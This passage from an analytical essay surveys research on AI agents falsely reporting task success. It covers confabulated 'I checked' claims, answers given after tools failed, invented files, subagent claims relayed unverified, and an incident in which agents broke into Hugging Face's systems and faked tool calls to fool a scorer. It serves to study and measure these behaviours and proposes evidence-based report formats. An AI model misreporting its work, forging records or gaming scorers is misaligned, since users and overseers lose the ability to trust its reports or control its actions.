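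The claim about the outcome was false, but the agent may well have believed it. It had just seen the plugin start, and it invited the user to try again, which would be odd if it expected the plugin to fail. But the test used none of OpenCode's real services, so the agent hadn't observed the outcome the user cared about. It partly conveyed this by saying "should", but not when it assured the user that the plugin wouldn't hang.

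Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the test result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user would still have received the good news and would have known exactly what to test. The agent only needed to separate what it had seen from what it expected, which didn't require running another command.

Gupta's case would fit the same subtype, because Gemini CLI treated a series of real move commands as proof that the files were in the folder. But Report A might not fit it. If move commands are reliable on the agent's system, the records support its conclusion, just as they did when an agent inferred that *npm install* had created a file. By design, Yang and colleagues' method flags unchecked beliefs only when the grounds for them are weak. It also can't show that all 56 claims were sincere, because the records show that the evidence fell short of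 the claim but not whether the agent noticed.

Smyth and colleagues found that an agent can also hold an unchecked belief when the evidence is in front of it. They asked a model to check a single defective proof. Some of its reports approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. These reports also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof it was given, but they don't claim to have established this.

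If they are right, the model resembles the people in the choice blindness experiment, who looked at the wrong photograph and explained why they had chosen it. Its claim to have checked line by line was false in an important sense, but a transcript would show only that it had opened the file, so looking for a missing command would not reveal the overclaim.

### Failures that the customer can see

Advani studied 9,876 simulated conversations between customers and AI agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of these (35.6% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't help or handed the customer over to a person. The remaining 361 were unclear.

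They were also much more common in some areas than in others, accounting for 45% of failures in airline conversations and about 47% in retail, but only 3% (15 cases) in telecom. Only the agent could change the company's records in the airline and retail tasks, whereas the simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check independently whether the problem was solved. If the agent wrongly announced a success, the telecom customer was likely to point out the error before the conversation ended.

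Advani doesn't claim that this caused the difference, because there was only one area of this kind and it differed from the others in many ways. The labelling method could also have contributed, because Advani identified false successes by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "your refund has been processed", some of which suit airlines and shops better than phone companies. But 18% of the telecom failures were unclear, and even if all of these were false successes, the share would rise to only 21%, less than half the figure for airlines.

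In telecom, a customer who says "It still doesn't work" corrects an agent that sincerely thought the problem was solved. The same reply makes it pointless for an agent to lie. Both effects would lower the rate of false success, so the low rate doesn't show that agents were more honest about telecom.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that the Qwen model typically explained in its reasoning why the action should have worked and then, without checking, told the customer that it had. Reasoning this way might lead an agent to believe something it never observed, or it might be how the agent justifies a claim it was going to make anyway.

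Advani repeated the analysis with older models that worked with simulated apps, such as email and payments. These agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database at the end of a task, so the labels didn't depend on how they phrased their messages. In the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, the agents recorded "success" 75.8% of the time. The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). A long series of commands that only read data was one of the best predictors of a false success. An agent that reads a customer's payment history and then reports a payment falls between Report B and Report D, because it never issued the payment command.

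Reading the record doesn't always reveal a false success. Advani gave five AI judges transcripts of customer conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Their AUC, the measure used above for MCAIR, never exceeded 0.65, even when Advani told some of them exactly what the agent was supposed to do. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages.

Yang and colleagues did much better with a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when just asked to find unfaithful claims. The tasks were different from Advani's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that "Did the agent list the folder?" is a better question for a judge than "Did the agent succeed?"

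### Success reported after a visible failure

Guo and colleagues tested agents in situations like the one in Report C. They wrote 200 tasks that an agent could not properly complete, such as answering a question from a file that none of its tools could open. They gave these tasks to agents based on eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives averages across the models.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average rate |
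|---|---|---|
| No tool could open the file | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.50% |
| The file didn't contain the information needed | Answered without saying so | 76.36% |
| The file wouldn't open, but a similar one nearby would | Used the other file without saying so | 53.64% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Didn't report that the download had failed | 72.05% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Didn't report that the download had failed | 60.68% |

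Agents also made up a file and passed it off as the real one in 22% of cases in one kind of download task and 45% in the other. GPT-5 often made up a file too, but labelled it as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. A similar label would have made the Philadelphia tip harmless.

In some of these cases, the logs make honest error hard to believe. One agent had to find a dose of the drug Xarelto in a file. Its log read "Dose found: None", but it then reported a specific dose and gave a plausible explanation for it. Since the agent had just printed that it found no dose in the file, it is unlikely to have believed that it had read one there.

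Other cases are less clear. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch and carry on as if the tool had worked. If so, some of the agents were closer to making an honest mistake, like an agent in Report C that thinks the error doesn't matter. Many tasks also required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, with no obvious place to mention a broken tool. Answering "B" without having read the file is at least misleading, but it isn't the same as writing "I read the file, and the answer is B."

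When the researchers removed the format requirement, the share of failures that DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus didn't report fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and Kimi K2's fell from 95% to 72.5%. In a separate test, they told agents not to guess and to report any problems. This reduced the unreported share from 63.8% to 25% for the DeepSeek model and from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2. The instruction might have led agents that had missed the problem to look more carefully, and made agents that had noticed it more willing to say so.

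### How common false reports are in real work

All of these rates come from tests, except those from Yang and colleagues' classification, which covers only claims that users had already challenged. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are in general, Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 435 reports by coding agents working for real users. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

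A typical report makes several claims, so this doesn't mean that 37% of what agents say is false. Yang and colleagues don't give a rate per claim, but the accuracy figures for their detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims on which they scored it were unfaithful. The developers in the sample had chosen to publish their sessions, and companies' private projects may be different.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, counted only problems that users complained about. In 20,574 real sessions, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. That is much lower than Yang and colleagues' figure would suggest. The samples differ, but one likely reason is that developers have to notice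 a false report before they can complain about it. They would also have no reason to complain about the lucky variant of Report B, in which the files arrived.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems fell. However, when Tang and colleagues analysed code editor and terminal sessions separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Terminal sessions had more misreporting and became more common over the period, which may account for part of the rise.

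Tang and colleagues also had an AI model read the conversations and try to identify the cause of each problem. It couldn't do so in 48.17% of misreporting cases. A developer's complaint may establish that the report was false, but it rarely shows whether the agent skipped a check, ignored an error or misread a result.

### What developers measure, and claims passed on from other agents

Developers have started to report this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Both phrases describe a mismatch between what the model claimed and what happened, without specifying what the model believed.

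Anthropic does say what a model knows when it describes other kinds of dishonesty. It reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to say something "it knows to be false" more often than recent Claude models do, provided it expects little harm to result. To support a statement like that, a developer needs evidence of what the model knows, such as its answers to neutral questions, which a count of false completion claims doesn't provide.

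Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent to which the main agent delegates part of its work. The main agent may sincerely believe a subagent's claim, but it misrepresents the basis for that claim if it tells the user that it verified the claim itself.

OverclaimBench can't detect this problem, because Smyth and colleagues count a file as opened if either the main agent or a subagent opened it. But they did test how delegation affects coverage in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

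| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that left out the gap | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 19.3% | 6.2% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. Delegation still reduced the number of misleading reports, from about 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the incomplete reviews, explicit false claims became less common, but the share that didn't mention the gap more than doubled, possibly because the main agent often didn't know what its subagents had skipped. Even without knowing that, a main agent can report which parts it didn't read itself.

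Claude Fable 5 did this in one of its reviews. It listed the parts it had read, said it had given the rest to a search agent, and added that it had checked the agent's main findings before including them.

### Which findings bear on Reports B and C

The table sorts the studies by what they can catch. "Mixed" means that the study counts such cases but can't separate them from others.

| | Unchecked belief, as in A or B | Success despite a visible failure, as in C | "I checked" when the result happened to be right |
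|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Only if the agent also claims work it didn't do | Not tested | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, if the grounds are weak | Mixed | Yes |
| Advani | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Rarely arises | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | Only if a developer notices |

The best evidence that agents report untested beliefs comes from Yang and colleagues' 56 claims, and the best evidence that they report success even when it contradicts what they have seen comes from Guo and colleagues' logs. The two studies cover different models and tasks, so their results can't be used to determine which behavior is more common.

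Researchers could learn more from a fairly simple experiment that gives the same agent the same file-moving task in three versions: one where the moves work, one where they fail silently and one where they fail with an error message. If the agent wrote "I checked" when it hadn't looked, and did so about equally often in all three, the error message would not be affecting its reports. If it did this only when the output was blank, its false reports would mostly resemble B, and requiring it to list the folder before reporting might be enough to prevent them.

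## How much a report is worth as evidence

A forum post in September 2026 questioned whether an agent's report of success is worth anything as evidence. Its author had run a browser agent, which uses web pages by clicking and typing, 160 times, 20 for each combination of two models and four small tasks. After each run, a separate program checked the page. The agents often failed but never reported failure, so the author concluded that, at least on these tasks, their reports carried no information about whether they had done the work.

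According to the post, 155 of 160 runs ended with a report of success, but only 64 of those reports (41%) were true. In the other five runs, the agent ran out of steps without reporting anything. All 40 reports about logging in to a website were true, while 38 of the 40 about a counting task were false. Because the agents reported success on both tasks, a user would have needed to know about the tasks themselves to tell which reports to trust.

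This conclusion doesn't hold for all reports. When the author cut off the login session halfway through, one of the models, Mistral Small, noticed and reported the failure in 18 out of 20 runs. A report of success from that model on that task would therefore be some evidence of success.

### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of how much a piece of evidence is worth is the likelihood ratio:

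probability of the report if the agent did the work ÷ probability of the report if it didn't.

The user multiplies the odds they would have given before reading the report by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the 160 runs, every agent that finished the work reported success, as did every agent that failed but still gave a report, so the ratio was almost exactly 1.

Mistral Small reported success in all 20 uninterrupted logins and in 2 of the 20 interrupted ones. Its ratio for the login task was 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which would raise a user's confidence from 50% to 91%. But with only 20 interrupted runs, any ratio from about 3 to 80 would fit the results.

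OverclaimBench, the file-review test, allows a similar calculation with newer models. Agents opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 runs (32%). In the other 774, they falsely claimed a complete review 409 times. Suppose that every agent that did open all the files also said so. The ratio is then

1 ÷ (409 / 774) ≈ 1.9,

and the odds of a complete review go from 366:774 to 366:409, or from 32% to 47%. A user who reads "I reviewed every file" should still think it slightly more likely that the agent didn't.

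The ratio of 1.9 is an upper limit because it assumes that every complete review claimed to be complete. Smyth and colleagues had their judge model classify only the incomplete reviews, so the true share is unknown, but some complete reviews lacked the claim. In one, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of 100 files and then described its scope as a list of topics. If 70% of complete reviews made the claim, the ratio would be 1.3, and a review that made it would have a 39% probability of being complete. If fewer than 53% did, the claim would be evidence against a complete review.

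The 32% starting point also comes from tasks that the researchers deliberately made long. Someone already 90% sure the agent would finish a shorter review could apply the same ratio and reach 94%, provided agents make false claims about as often on shorter tasks.

The pooled figure is right only if the user doesn't know which model wrote the report. The table shows the same calculation for five of the twelve models, again on the assumption that the model reported every complete review as complete.

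| Model | Complete reviews | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 2.9 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 1.7 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 1.4 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 1.4 | 55% |

Grok-4.6 may look by far the most trustworthy only because it seldom reports whether a review is complete. If it made the claim in only 10% of its complete reviews, its ratio would be 1. The chance that a claim is true also depends on how often the model completes its reviews. Claude Fable 5 has one of the lowest ratios in the table, but it completed more reviews than the others, so its claim was more likely to be true than GPT-5.6-terra's. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed none of its 40 reviews, so all 22 of its claims were false.

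### Why an admission is worth more

Agents admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews, or about 20%. Nobody measured how often agents admit a gap that doesn't exist, but suppose they do so in 1% of complete reviews. An admission would then be about 20 times as likely in an incomplete review as in a complete one, and it would raise the probability that a review is incomplete from 68% to 98%. If the rate of false admissions were 5%, the probability would be 89%.

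Advani's results with simulated apps give a better comparison because they cover both successful and failed tasks. The two types of agent that sometimes reported failure recorded "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times. The other 589 were all the tasks that they completed and reported on, so a record of "success" has a ratio of 1.3 and raises the probability that the task was completed only from 24% to 29%. The agents recorded "fail" 454 times and were apparently right every time. With no false admissions in 589 completed tasks, the true rate of false admissions is probably below 0.5%, so an admission of failure probably has a ratio of nearly 50 or more. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and these figures leave out runs in which the agent recorded nothing.

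Advani also excluded two other types of agent, whose 2,602 entries were all "success". These entries were uninformative for the same reason as the reports in the 160 runs.

An agent that is trying to look successful has no reason to invent a failure. Neither does an agent that writes whatever usually follows a finished task. But this asymmetry depends on the model, and some recent ones may reverse it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to report how far along they were. They used the telecom part of the customer-service simulation that Advani had studied, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

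- it still needs information;
- it is ready to act;
- it has changed something but hasn't finished;
- it has completed the task.

To find the right tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and looked at its state. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in all 726 messages it sent in the middle of a task. After the task was complete, it was right in only 48% of 135 messages, and its wrong tags all named an earlier stage. (These figures ignore an extra wrapper around its replies, which broke the format that the researchers had asked for.)

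This model's "completed" tag was much stronger evidence than its tag saying that work remained. The tag saying that work remained was only about twice as likely when work did remain as when it didn't. The "completed" tag appeared at most once in 956 messages from unfinished tasks, which made it at least 400 times as likely when the task was finished. Part of the difference may come from how the model understood the tag. The simulation counts some tasks as complete once the agent hands the customer over to a person, but the model may have used "completed" only for problems that someone had solved.

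In each of these cases, a statement is strong evidence if the agent rarely makes it when it is false. Admissions of failure usually meet that condition, but a user who relies on one agent every day would do better to find out which of that agent's statements meet it.

### What the classification changes

If a report turns out to be wrong, the user has to decide how much to trust the agent's other claims. Suppose the night guard's log has 20 entries, and the back door it lists as checked is found unlocked. If he tried the handle and misjudged it, the other 19 entries are about as reliable as before. But if he wrote "checked" from habit without trying it, he may have written the others the same way.

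The right follow-up also depends on what went wrong. After an honest error, having the same agent check again is usually enough. The agent that wrote Report A has no stake in being right, and if it lists the folder, the output will show that the files are missing. It could look in the wrong folder again, so the user should ask for the full path.

If the agent is confabulating, asking it again may only produce the same story. Suppose an OverclaimBench agent claims a complete review, the user asks whether it read everything, and it says yes. If the second statement comes from the same false memory as the first, it has a ratio of 1 and the probability of a complete review stays at 47%. If the two statements were independent, the user could multiply the ratios, 1.9 × 1.9 ≈ 3.6, and raise the probability to 63%. Asking several copies of an agent also adds no evidence if they all work from the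 same mistaken summary. It is better to ask which command opened a particular file, because the user can look that up.

If the agent is lying, it may also shape the evidence it offers. It could show only the test that passed, point to an output from before the last change, or even forge the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Some agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts, and tested ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than a user, but a user who suspects a lie should choose the check, run it without the agent's help, and rely only on logs that the agent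 can't edit.

Suppose move commands work 95% of the time. If an agent invented its observation, its claim to have checked leaves the probability that the files moved at 95%. But if a share *r* of agents look in the folder and write "I checked, and the files are in the folder" only when they see the files, while the rest write it whatever happened, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). This means it is that many times as likely if the files are there as if they aren't.

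| Share of agents that really look | Ratio | Probability that the files are there |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 97.4% |
| None | 1 | 95% |

In the last row, the user can still be 95% sure of the files, but only because move commands usually work.

Often the user can't tell which of these happened. Whichever it was, they can look in the folder to find out where the files are, but that won't show whether to trust the agent next time.

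### The personal-knowledge rule

Courts have long had to separate what a witness saw from what the witness concluded. Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The rule makes an exception for expert witnesses, who may give opinions based on facts that other people observed. The guard could testify that he turned the key and walked on. If he then said the bolt had caught, the other side could object that he never tried the handle.

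By this standard, the agent in Report A could testify about its commands and the text they returned, but not about what is in the folder. The agent in Report D did nothing to the files, so it would have no action on them to testify about.

The rule's obvious weakness is that a witness's own testimony can be enough to establish personal knowledge. A witness could meet it by saying "I tried the handle", and "I checked" in Report B would meet it in the same way. In court, the witness is under oath and the other side can ask questions. A user who has the transcript doesn't need to depend on those safeguards, because they can look for the check themselves.

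### A report that states its basis

An agent could apply the same distinction in its final report by sorting its statements under four headings and linking each one to a record. For Report A, with twelve files, it might look like this:

| Heading | Statement | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Done | I issued one command to create the folder and twelve to move the files. | Commands 1 to 13 |
| Observed | None of the commands returned an error. | Outputs 1 to 13 |
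| Inferred | The twelve files are in the folder, because these commands normally work. | Commands and outputs 1 to 13 |
| Not checked | I haven't listed the folder. | No listing command in the transcript |

This report is no harder to write than Report B, and the user can immediately see what to do next. The agent in Report C would have to put the error message under "Observed", and the agent in Report D would have nothing to put under "Done".

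Several research groups have built parts of such a system, mostly for software that checks an agent's work afterwards. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) ties each type of claim to a type of record. A claim that the agent used a certain tool must cite that event in the transcript, and a claim that an action changed something must also cite the final state. In Gupta's case, the final state would have shown that there was no folder.

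*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks an agent's work into small claims and has a language model label each one as supported by the evidence, undermined by it, or unverified. It includes the third label because agents commonly fail to confirm that an action succeeded, even when the action was right. This happened in Report A, and labelling the claim only "true" or "false" would misdescribe it.

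In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose checks and judge the results, but only an ordinary program can award a pass. The system reports "not verified" both when a check failed and when it was unavailable. A user would also want to know which happened, since only a failed check might mean that something is broken.

An agent can defeat the format by leaving a line out of "Not checked". *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking the results of agent tests, deals with a similar problem by specifying in advance which records should exist. Any missing record is then visible, and the method can return a result of "the evidence doesn't justify any conclusion". Before a file-moving task starts, the user's software could list a folder listing as a required record, then fill in "Not checked" itself if the agent never produces one.

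### Whether such reports work

No study among these tests the complete four-part report, but several test pieces of it, with mixed results.

Agents describe evidence more accurately when tools present it clearly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleadingly worded tool output with output that stated the limits of the results. With the misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of claim. Clear wording reduced the rate to 8% for claims about the scope of a search, 20% for claims about uncertain estimates, and zero for claims that a count was complete.

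Agents still got the source of an identifier wrong 94% of the time. They presented a document's number as the number of a scan, even when the output labelled it as a document. This is a serious problem for a report that links every statement to a record, because an agent could cite the wrong record. Having the software fill in the last column of the table would be safer.

Supplying the records doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave coding agents receipts for the checks on their work. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the receipts supported. Someone who checked only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

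Wang and colleagues found that many agents can't reliably choose even among four simple tags. Four of the eleven models they ran on the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before acting and nearly 90% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. When models with this pattern were wrong mid-task, they usually understated their progress by reporting a stage they had already passed. False claims of completion made up 10% to 18% of the wrong tags.

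The researchers then built scripted conversations to test what would narrow the gap between the model's reports during a task and at the end. Telling the model the correct stage generally didn't close the gap. A reminder just before the reply raised accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points, while the significant gaps ranged from 29 to 89 points. In many of the failures, the model gave no report or went ahead with its next action instead of reporting.

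False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The agents may have meant that their own part was done. A separate line in the report for work that someone else still has to do would let them say so.

The most encouraging result is that models complied 99% of the time when the researchers asked for a fixed signal only in the final reply. A final report is the natural place for the four headings, so agents might remember to include them. But adding a fixed signal is much easier than sorting a dozen statements by their basis, and a model that always fills in "Observed" may list things there that it did not observe.

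Reporting requirements can also get in the way of the work. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, agents that had to report their stage with a marker completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose sessions ended when they stopped issuing commands. The two groups had different instructions and stopping rules, so the reporting itself may not have caused the difference. In 22.7% of the runs that required markers, the session ended because a marker was missing. When a report is missing, it is better to check the work than to abandon it.

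### The cost of checking

Users hand work to agents to save time, and checking every claim would use up much of the time saved. But leaving claims unchecked can lose time too. In the disputes that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. The median working time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases account for much of the average. These figures leave out the time users spent reading, thinking and running their own tests.

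A one-minute check that would prevent a 12.7-minute problem is worth doing whenever the chance of the problem is above about 8%. If a mistake would destroy a day's work (480 minutes), the threshold falls to just over 0.2%. On these figures, someone who is 95% sure that the files moved could reasonably carry on without checking, but should check before deleting the backup.

A company with thousands of conversations a day can't make this decision one report at a time. Advani therefore trained a simple program to rank customer conversations by how likely they were to contain a false success, so that people could review the most suspicious ones.

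| Share of conversations reviewed | False successes found | Reviewed conversations that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best AI judge found only 13% of the false successes when people reviewed 10% of the conversations, and it took about four seconds per conversation, compared with about a millisecond for the program. But the program relies on wording that differs between businesses. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUC was only about 0.7. A simpler version reached 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new area. To get those labels, someone has to find out what happened in 200 conversations without relying on what the agent said.
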